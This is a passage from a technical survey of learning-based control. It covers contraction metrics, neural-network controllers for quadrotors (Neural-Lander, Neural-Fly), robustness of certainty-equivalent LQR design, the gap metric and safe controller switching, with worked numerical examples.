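For a fixed linear system, J is the constant matrix A, and with a constant M the condition becomes the Lyapunov inequality AᵀM + MA ⪯ −2λM. If A has rows (−1, 0) and (10, −1), the condition fails when M is the identity, because neighbouring trajectories can move apart for a while. It holds at λ = 0.5 when M = diag(100, 1), which gives V = 100δx₁² + δx₂².

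A nonlinear system can diverge even when J has stable eigenvalues at every point, for the same reason that switching between two stable matrices can cause divergence. The term dM/dt accounts for this by counting any change in the metric along the trajectory against the decay, much as the factor μ did in the dwell-time bound.

### How contraction differs from a Lyapunov function

Contraction guarantees that trajectories converge to each other, with no target needed, whereas a Lyapunov function shows that they converge to a chosen target. Tsukamoto and colleagues illustrate the difference with dx/dt = −x + eᵗ. Its Jacobian is −1, so the system contracts at rate 1 and the gap between any two solutions shrinks as e^(−t), but every solution goes to infinity. Contraction is therefore useful only if one of the trajectories is worth following. Once the engineer makes the desired trajectory x_d(t)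 a solution of the closed loop, every other solution converges to it, even if x_d keeps changing.

The reverse can also happen. Another of their examples is

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₁² − x₂.

The function ½‖x‖² proves that every solution goes to zero exponentially, but the same quadratic form in δx doesn't prove contraction, and no metric with fixed bounds can prove it over the whole plane. From the state (0, h) with h above 1, a small displacement in x₁ grows by a factor of e^(h−1)/h before it starts to shrink. This factor is about 11 for h = 5 and about 810 for h = 10, so no constant √(m₂/m₁) bounds it for every starting state.

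Sometimes an engineer needs convergence only between two particular trajectories, as in Slotine and Li's robot-arm controller. If the parameters are known, we can treat the inertia and velocity matrices as given functions of time, which makes the remaining equation linear in the joint velocity. Both the actual velocity q̇ and the adjusted desired velocity q̇_r solve this equation. It is contracting in the metric given by the arm's inertia matrix, so q̇ converges to q̇_r.

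A "contraction mapping", a similar term from the theory of metric spaces, is a function F with ‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ r‖x − y‖ for some r < 1. Applying F repeatedly from any starting point leads to a single fixed point. In discrete time, the contraction condition is JᵀM(k+1)J ⪯ r²M(k). If the system and the metric never change, this condition makes the system a contraction mapping in the weighted distance. If the system changes from step to step, its trajectories still converge to each other, but there may be no fixed point. For a switched linear system and a constant M, the condition is the same as the one for a common quadratic Lyapunov function.

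### The robustness bound

Suppose that x_d is a trajectory of a contracting loop, and that the real system has an extra term d(x, t) that never exceeds d in size. The length of the curve between the real state and x_d, measured with M, shrinks at rate λ and grows by at most √m₂ · d per unit of time. It therefore settles at or below √m₂ · d/λ. Converting back to ordinary distance divides by √m₁, which gives

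final distance ≤ (d/λ) · √(m₂/m₁).

With λ = 2, m₂/m₁ = 4 and d = 0.5, the final distance is at most 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. A state that starts 3 units away is within about 1.24 after one unit of time and within 0.60 after two.

The ratio m₂/m₁ can affect the bound as much as the rate does. In the linear example above, λ is 0.5 and the ratio is 100, so the bound is 20d, and no other diagonal weighting improves it. A constant disturbance of size d moves the resting state by at most about 10.1d, so the bound here is too large by a factor of about two, which is mild for a stability proof.

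This bound gives one way to extend a certificate from the model to the plant. If the loop computed on the model is contracting and d is the difference between plant and model, the plant stays within the stated distance of the model's trajectory. But the bound on d must hold everywhere the plant goes, not only where the data were collected.

### Designing a loop that contracts

In *Control Contraction Metrics and Universal Stabilizability*, Manchester and Slotine (2013) look for a metric before choosing the controller, which so far was given. For a plant dx/dt = f(x) + B(x)u, a control contraction metric M must make displacements δx shrink without feedback in the directions that the input cannot affect, meaning those with BᵀM δx = 0. Feedback makes displacements shrink in the other directions. If such a metric exists, every trajectory that the plant can follow can also be stabilised, a property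 they call universal stabilizability.

Their condition becomes a linear matrix inequality at each state when written in terms of M⁻¹, so the search for a metric is convex. For linear systems the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. The controller then finds the shortest path, measured by M, from the desired state to the actual one and adds up small feedback corrections along it. With constant M and B, the path is a straight line and the result is ordinary linear feedback. In general the path is curved, and the controller must recompute it at every instant.

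Neural contraction metrics reduce this computation. An engineer computes metrics offline at many sample states and trains a network to reproduce them, so the controller evaluates the network instead of solving an optimisation problem. The engineer can choose the metrics to minimise the final distance in the robustness bound, balancing a fast contraction rate against a small ratio m₂/m₁.

The learned controller differs from the exact one. Tsukamoto, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Overview of Neural Contraction Metrics for Learning-based Control*, assume that this difference is at most ε₀ plus ε₁ times the distance from the target trajectory. If a unit of input error changes dx/dt by at most L, the guaranteed rate falls from λ to

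λ′ = λ − Lε₁√(m₂/m₁),

and the final distance is at most (Lε₀ + d)/λ′ times √(m₂/m₁). In the numerical example, with L = 1 and ε₀ = 0, a value of ε₁ = 0.5 halves the rate to 1 and doubles the final distance to 1. At ε₁ = 1 the rate is zero and the guarantee is gone.

The theorem lets the error grow with distance, so it does not have to assume from the start that the error is bounded. However, ε₀ and ε₁ must hold over a whole set of states. Tsukamoto and colleagues defend this on the empirical grounds that networks generalise well to unseen cases from almost the same distribution as their training data. This evidence is weaker than the rest of the proof, and a controller that changes its own behaviour may well leave that distribution.

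More recent designs train the controller and the metric together. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) bounds the contraction condition over an entire region during training. If the metric meets an extra condition, the controller is u = π(x) − π(x_d) + u_d, where π is the network and u_d is the input that goes with x_d. Computing u takes two evaluations of π and no path search. *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (2025) and *ContractionPPO* (2026) use contraction metrics in reinforcement learning. *ContractionPPO* applies them to robot locomotion and gives the metric network measurements that the policy does not receive.

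### Adapting with a contraction metric

*Contraction Metrics in Adaptive Nonlinear Control* (Lopez and Slotine, 2019) combines control contraction metrics with adaptation. It replaces the term eᵀPe in the Lyapunov function of model reference adaptive control with the squared length of the shortest path between x and x_d. The rest of the derivation is the same. This extends the method to plants with no known closed-form Lyapunov function, including some with fewer inputs than degrees of freedom.

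The simplest version requires the matching condition, under which one metric works for every parameter value. *Universal Adaptive Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2020) removes this requirement by using a family of metrics, one for each possible parameter vector θ. The controller uses the metric for its current estimate and also recomputes the desired trajectory from that estimate. Updating the estimate can therefore change the measured distance to the target even if the plant has not moved, and the stability proof has to account for this. A later version by Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine represents the parameter-dependent metric with a network, which avoids the integrals along shortest paths.

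### Why the learner itself may not contract

These adaptive controllers make the tracking error go to zero, but the plant and learner together need not contract. Take the smallest loop with two unknown parameters,

de/dt = −e + φ₁ + φ₂, dφ₁/dt = −e, dφ₂/dt = −e,

where e is the tracking error and φ₁ and φ₂ are the parameter errors. Start two copies with the same e, but with parameter errors of (1, 0) and (0, 1). The sums are equal, so e is the same in both copies at every moment, and so are the updates. The gap of (1, −1) between their parameter errors therefore never closes. No metric can make this joint system contract, because contraction would force the two copies together.

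The function e² + φ₁² + φ₂² never increases. This property, called semi-contraction, is weaker than contraction. It is enough to show that e goes to zero, but it gives no rate λ, so the robustness bound does not apply. A small disturbance can then move the parameters a long way in the direction that does not affect e.

Persistent excitation removes such directions, but weak excitation makes convergence slow. With one parameter and a constant regressor y, the loop is de/dt = −e + yφ and dφ/dt = −ye. Its decay rate is 0.5 at y = 1 but only about 0.01 at y = 0.1. If the true parameter changes at a constant speed v, the size of the parameter error settles at v/y², which is 100 times larger at y = 0.1 than at y = 1. Jenkins and colleagues showed that even with excitation, a model reference adaptive loop may have no single decay rate that holds for all starting errors.

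The other option is leakage. Adding −0.1 times each estimate to its update makes the two-parameter loop contract at a guaranteed rate without any excitation, but the estimates converge to biased values. If the true parameters are 3 and −1, both estimates settle at about 0.95, and a tracking error of about 0.1 remains.

### Neural-Lander

A quadrotor close to the ground flies through its own disturbed airflow, which changes its lift in ways that simple formulas capture poorly. In *Neural Lander*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018) trained a network with four hidden layers to predict the resulting force from the drone's height, velocity, attitude and motor commands. The data came from an expert pilot flying a 1.47 kg drone for about six minutes. The learning was offline, so the network did not change in flight.

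The controller subtracts the predicted force from the desired rotor force. But the prediction depends on the motor commands, which the controller is still computing. It therefore has to solve u = F(u), which it does by inserting the previous command on the right. This converges if F is a contraction mapping. For the scalar equation u = 2 − g(u), each pass at least halves the error if the slope of g never exceeds 0.5 in absolute value. With g(u) = 1.5u, each pass increases the error by 50%.

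Shi and colleagues control the slope through spectral normalisation, which rescales each weight matrix during training so that the product of the matrices' largest singular values stays at or below a chosen limit L. This product bounds the slope of the whole network because a matrix's largest singular value limits how much its layer can stretch the difference between two inputs, and rectified linear units never increase that difference. In a network with five weight matrices, a limit of 0.5 allows each matrix a largest singular value of about 0.87 if all five are equal. The iteration converges if L times the norm of B₀⁻¹ is below one, where B₀ is the matrix that turns motor commands into thrust and torque.

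That result concerns the computation of the command, with the drone's state held fixed. A separate Lyapunov argument covers the flight. It shows that the combined position and velocity error s converges exponentially to within

ε_m / (k − Lρ),

where ε_m is the largest prediction error, k is the smallest feedback gain, and ρ limits how much the command changes from one step to the next relative to s. Shi and colleagues justify a small ρ by noting that the motor and attitude controllers run much faster than the position controller. The limit on ε_m is again an assumption about how well the network generalises.

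In ten take-offs and landings, a similar controller without the network stopped about 13 cm from the correct height because of the ground effect. Neural-Lander removed that error and reduced sideways drift by up to 90 per cent. In another test, the drone flew around an ellipse that passed partly over a table, using a network trained on extra data from that space. The height error fell from 15.3 cm to 2.7 cm.

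Without spectral normalisation, the same design sometimes produced unexpected commands and crashed. This supports using a slope limit, but doesn't show whether the crashes came from the failed iteration or from bad predictions. Only the normalised network showed a clear boundary at the table's edge, although a slope limit might be expected to blur sharp changes in the force.

### Neural-Fly

Wind changes during a flight, so a fixed network is not enough. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, split the unknown aerodynamic force into two factors:

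force ≈ Φ(x) a.

The network Φ depends on the drone's motion and stays fixed in flight. The vector a depends on the wind, and the controller updates it online. This is the linear structure that the Lyapunov designs require, with basis functions learned from data.

The training data consist of two minutes of flight in each of six constant winds, from 0 to 6.1 metres per second. A drone tilts into the wind, so Φ could learn to encode the wind from the tilt, leaving nothing for a to capture. To prevent this, O'Connell and colleagues trained a second network to predict the wind from the output of Φ, and rewarded Φ when those predictions were wrong.

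In flight, the estimate follows

dâ/dt = −ηâ − PΦᵀR⁻¹(Φâ − y) + PΦᵀs.

The first term is leakage at rate η. The second corrects the error in predicting the measured force y, and the third responds to the tracking error s. The matrix R reflects the noise in y, and P sets the learning rate, rising for parameters that are still uncertain. The leakage makes exponential convergence possible without persistent excitation. The position error converges to within a limit of the form

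C₁ · (error of Φ) + C₂ · (noise) + C₃ · (η‖a‖ + ‖da/dt‖),

where each quantity is its largest value over time. The last part combines the bias from leakage with the speed at which the wind changes.

O'Connell and colleagues flew a 2.6 kg quadrotor around a figure of eight in a wind tunnel, with six 6.28-second laps in each wind condition. The table gives the mean position error in centimetres.

| Controller | No wind | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | 8.5 + 2.4 sin t m/s |
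|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear, with integral term | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| L1 adaptive | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| Incremental dynamic inversion | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| Neural-Fly, constant Φ | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly, Φ from another drone | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

The row with a constant Φ uses the same update rule without a learned network, so comparing it with the last row shows how much the learning itself helps. The network reduces the error by 35 to 42 per cent in winds within the training range, by 22 or 23 per cent in the two stronger constant winds, and by 43 per cent in the varying wind. Outdoors, with satellite positioning and winds up to about 5 metres per second, the mean error was 7.5 cm.

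All six controllers completed the laps, so these flights measure accuracy but don't test the stability theorem. The theorem also assumes that the commanded force acts instantly. On the real drone, computing and communication delays added up to 15 to 30 milliseconds, and the drone then had to tilt before the force changed direction. O'Connell and colleagues leave flight near the motors' limits to future research.

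### Models that contract for every weight value

An engineer can also build contraction into the model itself. A simple recurrent network, whose state feeds back into it at each step, has the form

x(k+1) = tanh(W x(k) + B u(k)).

The slope of tanh never exceeds one, so the network contracts by a factor of 0.9 per step if the norm of W is at most 0.9. Setting W = 0.9V/max(1, σmax(V)) ensures this for any matrix V, so the training algorithm can change V freely. Because every W satisfies the condition in the same metric, the network still contracts if the weights change at each step. Two copies with the same inputs and the same sequence of weights therefore converge to each other, which avoids the switching problem.

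With the identity as its metric, the restricted network cannot represent a stable system whose state swings far outward before settling. A contracting model also does not show that the plant contracts. If the plant is x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) and an engineer caps the model's coefficient on x(k) at 0.9, then without control the model's state settles while the plant's state grows by 20 per cent a step.

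Kim, Brenes and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning of Contractive Dynamical Representations for Composite Adaptive Control*, use a contracting model for disturbances that have their own dynamics, such as water sloshing in a vehicle's tank. In Neural-Fly, the model for a is simply da/dt = −ηa, so in the absence of new data the estimate just fades. Kim and colleagues replace it with

da/dt = A a + b,

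where networks compute A and b from the vehicle's measured motion and its commands. They construct A as −(β + μ)I − LLᵀ + K, with β fixed and positive, μ never negative, and K skew-symmetric. Since K cancels when A is added to its transpose, A + Aᵀ ⪯ −2βI for any weights, and the model contracts at rate β or faster. The controller can therefore start with a wrong guess about the state of the water, because the effect of that guess dies out. The weights stay fixed in operation and only a is estimated online.

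The theorem shows that the tracking error converges exponentially to a bounded region if the mismatch between the learned and true disturbance dynamics is bounded. Contraction is a plausible assumption for water in a tank, which loses energy, but it would be wrong for a source that keeps oscillating without being driven.

In tests, the controller drove a tracked vehicle carrying a pendulum and a tank 30 per cent full of water, with slippery tape on its tracks. The training data covered only an empty tank and one about 60 per cent full. In two consecutive double lane changes, the typical error in turning rate was 0.407 radians per second with the neural disturbance model, 0.468 with a model in which the disturbance simply fades, and 0.449 with no disturbance model. A linear disturbance model achieved 0.414 and the same position error as the neural model, so the neural model added little on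 this vehicle. It did better in a simulation of two oscillators joined by a strongly nonlinear spring, with force estimates arriving only once a second, where its mean squared tracking error was 27 per cent below that of the nearest competitor.

### Learning under a contraction constraint

Some recent work changes the controller or the model during operation and uses a fixed metric to limit the consequences. *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator* (2026) trains a policy directly on the machine, where exploratory actions could destabilise the loop. A filter solves a small optimisation problem to keep each action consistent with the contraction condition. It only needs to check one inequality at the current state, because every accepted action shrinks displacements in the same metric, whereas Ng and Kim's filter had to test products of many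 past matrices. The metric comes from a learned model of the actuator, so the protection on the real machine depends on that model's error.

*A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models* (2025) accounts for the model error explicitly. Model predictive control (MPC) repeatedly plans a short trajectory and applies its beginning. A Gaussian process is a regression method that attaches an error bar to each prediction. The controller uses a contraction metric computed offline to surround its plan with a tube, whose width depends on the contraction rate and the possible error. If the assumptions behind the error bars are right, the real trajectory stays inside the tube with a probability the engineer chooses. Better data can reduce the possible error and make the controller less cautious. With the numbers used earlier, reducing the possible error from 0.5 to 0.1 narrows the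 guaranteed distance from 0.5 to 0.1 without requiring a new metric.

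## How wrong can the learned model be before the real system is unstable?

For the scalar plant x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k), the certainty-equivalent loop is stable as long as the estimate of 1.2 is off by less than 1. With several states, the tolerable error depends on the whole closed loop and can be thousands of times smaller. This section describes how far the plant can differ from the estimated model before the loop becomes unstable, for a single controller designed once on that model.

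### The error a Lyapunov function can absorb

Let the model be (Â, B̂) and the controller u = Kx. The model's closed loop is L̂ = Â + B̂K, and the plant's is

A + BK = L̂ + E, with E = (A − Â) + (B − B̂)K.

If the two estimates are off by at most ε_A and ε_B, the size of E is at most ε_A + ε_B‖K‖. A high gain therefore magnifies any error in B̂.

Suppose that P satisfies the Lyapunov equation for the model, L̂ᵀPL̂ − P = −Q. Putting the plant's matrix in place of the model's gives

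(L̂ + E)ᵀP(L̂ + E) − P = −Q + L̂ᵀPE + EᵀPL̂ + EᵀPE.

The function V = xᵀPx still decreases on the plant if the three error terms are too small to cancel Q. It is enough that

2‖PL̂‖‖E‖ + ‖P‖‖E‖² < λ_min(Q),

where λ_min(Q), the smallest eigenvalue of Q, is the decay margin. The same P then proves stability for every plant within that distance of the model.

A second form of the condition is often easier to use. Suppose that each step on the model multiplies V by at most r, and let κ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of P. Measured by √V, the state shrinks by √r on the model, and the error adds at most √κ‖E‖ to that factor. The plant is stable if

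‖E‖ < (1 − √r)/√κ.

For the scalar plant, V = x² gives r = 0 and κ = 1, so the condition is ‖E‖ < 1, which is the exact stability limit. The condition also covers an error that changes from step to step, because V decreases under every E that satisfies it.

### Why a spectral radius gives no margin

A spectral radius of 0.9 seems to leave room for an error of about 0.1. For the matrix

T = [0.9 10; 0 0.9],

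from the earlier switching example, an error of 0.001 is already too much, as it was for S. If the zero becomes δ, the eigenvalues become 0.9 ± √(10δ), and at δ = 0.001 the larger one is 1.0. Had the corner entry been 1,000 instead of 10, an error of 0.00001 would have been enough, with the spectral radius still at 0.9. No positive tolerance follows from the spectral radius alone.

The square root is part of the trouble, since it rises infinitely steeply at zero. The underlying cause is that T is non-normal. A normal matrix, such as any symmetric one, has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, and an error of size ε moves its eigenvalues by at most ε. The eigenvectors of a non-normal matrix are not perpendicular and may be almost parallel. For a matrix with a full set of eigenvectors, the Bauer–Fike theorem bounds the effect. If L̂ = SΛS⁻¹, with the eigenvectors in the columns of S, then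 every eigenvalue of L̂ + E lies within

‖S‖ ‖S⁻¹‖ ‖E‖

of some eigenvalue of L̂. Changing the second 0.9 in T to 0.8 gives two eigenvectors about half a degree apart and makes ‖S‖‖S⁻¹‖ about 200. The theorem then guarantees stability for errors below 0.0005, while the smallest error that destabilises this matrix is about 0.002. For T itself the theorem gives nothing, because T has only one independent eigenvector.

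Other bounds don't use eigenvectors. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) proves the earlier bound on products for a single matrix M. If ‖Mᵏ‖ ≤ τρᵏ for every k, where τ is the transient growth, then the powers of M + E decay at rate ρ + τ‖E‖ or faster. *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Mania and colleagues, 2017) uses frequency responses. Its condition implies that the plant is stable whenever h‖E‖ < 1, where h is the most that the model's closed loop amplifies a sinusoidal disturbance at any frequency.

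| Test applied to T | Largest error it allows |
|---|---|
| Spectral radius, or Bauer–Fike | none |
| Lyapunov equation with Q = I | 0.00002 |
| Lyapunov function x₁² + (100x₂)² | 0.0005 |
| Transient growth, with ρ = 0.95 | 0.0007 |
| Frequency response | 0.001 |
| Smallest error that destabilises | 0.001 |

The first Lyapunov function wastes almost all of the available margin, so a failed test may be the fault of the certificate.

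The direction of the error matters as much as its size. Raising the 10 in T to 11 leaves both eigenvalues at 0.9, even though this error is a thousand times larger than the destabilizing one. Schoellig and colleagues describe two ways to state the uncertainty of a fitted linear model, a bound on the norm of each error matrix or an ellipsoid of plausible parameters. Unlike a norm bound, which is the same in all directions, an ellipsoid can be narrow in the directions that the data covered well. For a loop like T, the choice between them could determine whether an engineer can certify the loop.

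### Designing for every plant the data allow

Most of the precise results concern the linear-quadratic regulator. The engineer chooses positive definite matrices Q and R and looks for the controller that minimises the long-run average of xᵀQx + uᵀRu. For a known plant with random disturbances, the best controller is u = Kx with

K = −(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA,

where P solves the Riccati equation

P = AᵀPA − AᵀPB(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA + Q.

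The solution P also gives a Lyapunov function for the resulting loop, V = xᵀPx, because V falls by xᵀ(Q + KᵀRK)x at each undisturbed step. Every such design therefore comes with a stability certificate for the model it used.

Dean and colleagues proposed a three-step method called Coarse-ID control. The engineer first runs N separate experiments with random inputs and fits Â and B̂ by least squares, then bounds the errors ε_A and ε_B, and finally designs a controller for the whole set of plants within those bounds. The engineer can estimate the error bounds with the bootstrap, which simulates new data from the fitted model, refits it many times and measures how much the estimates vary.

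Finding the controller with the lowest worst-case cost is computationally intractable, so Dean and colleagues minimise an upper bound on that cost instead. They search over the loop's responses to disturbances, which makes most of the problem convex. Let g be a bound, computed from ε_A and ε_B, on how strongly the model error can feed back on itself through the loop. If g is below one, the controller stabilises the plant, and its cost there is at most its cost on the model divided by 1 − g. This ratio is the upper bound they minimise.

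The excess cost over the true optimum then grows at most in proportion to

ζ = (ε_A + ε_B‖K\*‖) h\*,

provided that ζ is at most 1/5. Here K\* is the best gain for the true plant and h\* is the peak amplification of the loop it produces. Since the estimation errors shrink like 1/√N, so does this bound on the excess cost. Dean and colleagues point out an awkward balance: strongly damped plants are easy to control but hard to estimate, and unstable plants are the reverse.

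Their simulated example has three weakly coupled states. Each grows by about 1 per cent a step by itself, and the objective penalises inputs a thousand times more heavily than states. After 60 experiments of six steps each, the certainty-equivalent controller stabilised the plant in only about 80 of 100 repetitions. Because inputs are penalised so heavily, even the optimal controller leaves the loop with a spectral radius of about 0.97, and an error of about 0.03 in the closed-loop matrix can destabilise it. The matrices are symmetric, so non-normality does not explain the failures.

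The engineer cannot tell the 20 failures from the 80 successes using the certainty-equivalent calculation. With the robust method, the engineer can tell when the uncertainty is too large because the method has no solution. However, the certainty-equivalent controller often performed better than the robust ones when it did stabilise the plant. Dean and colleagues also tried requiring only that the design be stable for all allowed errors, without minimising the worst-case bound, and this cut the excess cost by nearly a factor of ten.

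### Certainty equivalence costs the square of the error

Mania and colleagues explain that last result. When the errors are small, the stability constraint no longer affects the solution, and the robust method returns the certainty-equivalent controller. They prove that this controller's excess cost is at most a constant times ε², where ε bounds the error in both Â and B̂. With N experiments, the excess cost falls as 1/N.

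The reason is that the optimal gain sits at the bottom of a smooth cost function, where the slope is zero. For any stabilising gain K,

cost(K) − cost(K\*) = trace[Σ(K) (K − K\*)ᵀ(R + BᵀPB)(K − K\*)],

with Σ(K) the long-run covariance of the plant's state under K. A small model error changes the gain in proportion, so the right side grows with its square. But Σ(K) also grows, and it becomes infinite as the loop approaches instability. The scalar plant shows both effects, with Q = R = 1 and only the coefficient 1.2 unknown.

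| Estimate â | Error | Cost relative to the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 0.05 | 1.004 |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.016 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.36 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 34 |
| 0.38 | 0.82 | unbounded |

Doubling a small error roughly quadruples the excess. Past 0.4, the rule badly understates the danger.

The theorem therefore needs a threshold, and Mania and colleagues find it in three steps.

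1. A bound on the sensitivity of the Riccati equation limits the error in P to some f(ε), which is proportional to ε when ε is small.
2. The error in the gain is then at most 7Γ³f(ε), where Γ is one plus the largest of the norms of A, B, P and K\*. (They scale the cost so that R is at least the identity.)
3. The plant is stable if that gain error is below (1 − γ)/(2τ), where γ < 1 is a decay rate for the optimal closed loop and τ is its transient growth.

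The error threshold is low when the optimal closed loop decays slowly, when its state grows large before settling, or when the plant needs large controller gains. It also depends on how easily the input can move the state. No single threshold works for all plants. For example, if the plant is x(k+1) = x(k) + εu(k) and the estimated input coefficient is zero, the error is only ε, but no controller can stabilise the model and the Riccati equation has no usable solution.

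These thresholds are very cautious. For the scalar plant, the condition in step 3 requires an error below about 0.0016, although the loop in the table stays stable with an error of 0.8 in â. Dean and colleagues' theorem for the robust controller allows errors of about 0.07 in each coefficient. Such formulas are more useful for showing what makes a plant fragile than for approving a particular controller. They also contain A, B and K\*, which the engineer doesn't know.

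An engineer can check h‖E‖ < 1 without knowing the true system, since h comes from the model and the bound on E comes from the data. Dean and colleagues note that the test also applies to the certainty-equivalent controller. An engineer can compute that controller, accept it if it passes, and otherwise switch to a robust design or collect more data. The weak point is the error bound, which holds only if the plant is linear with the assumed number of states.

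In linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, the controller sees only noisy outputs and must also estimate the state. Mania and colleagues prove a quadratic bound for this setting too, but the threshold on model error falls with the fourth power of the transient growth. Because this threshold varies from plant to plant, their result is consistent with John Doyle's earlier proof that no single stability margin holds for all LQG controllers. *Sample Complexity of the Robust LQG Regulator with Coprime Factors Uncertainty* (2021) extends robust design from estimated models to LQG control, including for unstable plants.

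### A model is only good relative to a controller

So far the model has had the right form and slightly wrong numbers. Brian Anderson, who took part in the debate over Rohrs' counterexample, has stressed that if the form is wrong too, it makes no sense to call a model accurate without naming the controller. Two plants can respond almost identically by themselves, behave alike under a low gain and differ completely under a high one. The following pair does this:

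P₁ = 1/(s + 1) and P₂ = 1/[(s + 1)(0.03s + 1)²].

P₂ is P₁ with two extra lags of 0.03 seconds each. After a unit step in the input, both outputs rise to 1 and never differ by more than about 0.053. Under the feedback u = k(r − y) with k = 1, both outputs settle smoothly at half the command r. At k = 100, P₁ settles at 99 per cent of the command with a time constant of about 0.01 seconds, while P₂ oscillates at about six cycles per second with an amplitude that doubles roughly every 0.3 seconds. By Routh's test, the loop with P₂ is unstable for every gain above 70.7.

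Plants that behave differently without control can also respond similarly under feedback. On its own, 100/(s + 1) settles, while 100/(s − 1) diverges. Under u = r − y, their closed-loop poles are at −101 and −99, and their responses are almost the same. A learner that scores models by open-loop prediction error would therefore accept P₁ as a model of P₂ but reject either of these plants as a model of the other, even though it would work well under this feedback.

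The gap metric measures the difference that matters to feedback. In the version due to Glenn Vinnicombe, the distance between two single-input, single-output plants is the largest value, over all frequencies, of

|P₁ − P₂| / [√(1 + |P₁|²) √(1 + |P₂|²)],

as long as the plants pass a test that compares their unstable poles. If they fail it, the distance is 1, the maximum. A controller C has a matching stability margin, the smallest value over all frequencies of

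b(P, C) = |1 + PC| / [√(1 + |P|²) √(1 + |C|²)].

If C stabilises P₁ and b(P₁, C) exceeds the gap between P₁ and P₂, then C also stabilises P₂.

The gap between the first pair is about 0.056. The margin of a constant gain k on P₁ is 1/√(1 + k²), which is 0.71 at k = 1 and 0.01 at k = 100. The theorem therefore guarantees stability for every gain up to about 17.8, a limit that is too low by a factor of four, and correctly gives no guarantee at 100. For the plants 100/(s + 1) and 100/(s − 1), the gap is only 0.02.

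The metric depends on the choice of units. Rescaling the input so that the second pair becomes 1/(s + 1) and 1/(s − 1), and moving the gain of 100 into the controller, leaves the loops physically unchanged but changes the gap to 1. Engineers therefore have to scale the signals first, so that the gains they intend to use are near one.

### Redesigning in steps

If a model is trustworthy only near the controller under which it was identified, a learner should move from a cautious controller to an aggressive one in small steps, identifying the plant again in closed loop after each change. Engineers call one version of this the windsurfer approach, because a novice windsurfer also starts slowly and speeds up as control improves.

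The gap metric can also limit how far the controller moves at each update. The theorem is symmetric in plant and controller, so if C stabilises P, a new controller C′ will too, provided that the gap between C and C′ is below the margin b(P, C). For two constant gains, this gap is |k − k′| / [√(1 + k²) √(1 + k′²)]. An engineer can estimate b(P, C) by injecting test signals into the running loop and measuring the response, without assuming that the model is right.

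| Gain in use | Margin on the plant | Highest whole-number gain allowed next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.677 | 23 |
| 23 | 0.020 | 42 |
| 42 | 0.0055 | 54 |

The steps get smaller as the gain approaches the stability limit of 70.7, and no step crosses it. If the engineer had computed the first margin from the model P₁ instead, it would have been 0.707, and the same rule would have allowed any higher gain immediately. The margin the engineer used was only 0.03 lower, but it limited the gain to 23. A real measurement also has errors, which the engineer must subtract from the margin before using it.

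### Choosing safely among several models

Small steps are slow when the plant may lie anywhere in a wide range. One can instead prepare a list of models, each with a controller, so that every possible plant is close enough to some model for that model's controller to stabilise it. If the plant is x(k+1) = ax(k) + u(k) + w(k), with a anywhere between −5 and 5, ten models with â at −4.5, −3.5 and so on up to 4.5 are enough to put every possible a within 0.5 of some â. The controller u(k) = −âx(k) for the nearest model then at least halves the state at each step without disturbance. The list can become very long when there are more unknown parameters, since ten values for each of six would make a million models.

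Eventually the supervisor must connect a controller that has never run on this plant. Hespanha and Morse's supervisor picks the model with the best prediction score, but the controller designed for that model may still destabilise the plant. A safer rule is to connect a controller only if it would stabilise every plant still consistent with the data. If disturbances never exceed W, a measurement at state x confines the parameter a to an interval extending W/|x| on either side of the estimate, and the new controller must stabilise the plant for every value in that interval.

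This rule would have prevented the earlier failure, in which a measurement at x = 0.1 gave an estimate of 0.1 for a true coefficient of 1.2. With W = 0.11, that measurement is consistent with any a from −1.0 to 1.2. The controller designed for 0.1 stabilises the plant only if a is between −0.9 and 1.1, so the supervisor would have rejected that controller and kept the old one. With more than one state, the supervisor must also keep each approved controller in place long enough for the dwell-time conditions to hold.

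If the range is narrow, a single controller may stabilise every plant in it. In *Multitask LQG Control*, Toso, Fallah and colleagues (2026) train one controller for a family of linear plants and restrict the search to gains that stabilise every plant in the training set. For the scalar plant with a between 0.5 and 2, these are the gains strictly between 1 and 1.5. If a ranges from −5 to 5, no gain stabilises every plant. A shared controller also can't be optimal for every plant, and Toso and colleagues bound the resulting loss by how differently the plants behave in closed loop. Their search has to start from a controller that already stabilises every plant in the training set, and the safe switching rule likewise needs a stabilising controller to fall back on.

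## Can a controller learn an unknown system without first losing stability?

A learner that already has a stabilising controller can collect data without hurry, but one that lacks it has to experiment on a plant that may be diverging. Annaswamy and Fradkov trace this conflict to Feldbaum's 1960 work on dual control. Feldbaum pointed out that the input to an uncertain plant has to probe it enough for the learner to identify it, while being cautious enough to keep the loop stable. More probing gives the learner more information but can worsen control. Machine-learning researchers call this the exploration-exploitation trade-off.

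The ideal compromise between learning the plant and controlling it is usually too hard to compute. Since 2011, theorists have instead calculated how much performance simpler strategies for linear plants lose because the plant is unknown.

### Regret

The usual setting is the linear-quadratic regulator of the previous section. Let J\* be the lowest long-run average cost that a controller could achieve if it knew A and B. The regret after T steps is

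R(T) = Σ [x(t)ᵀQx(t) + u(t)ᵀRu(t)] − T J\*,

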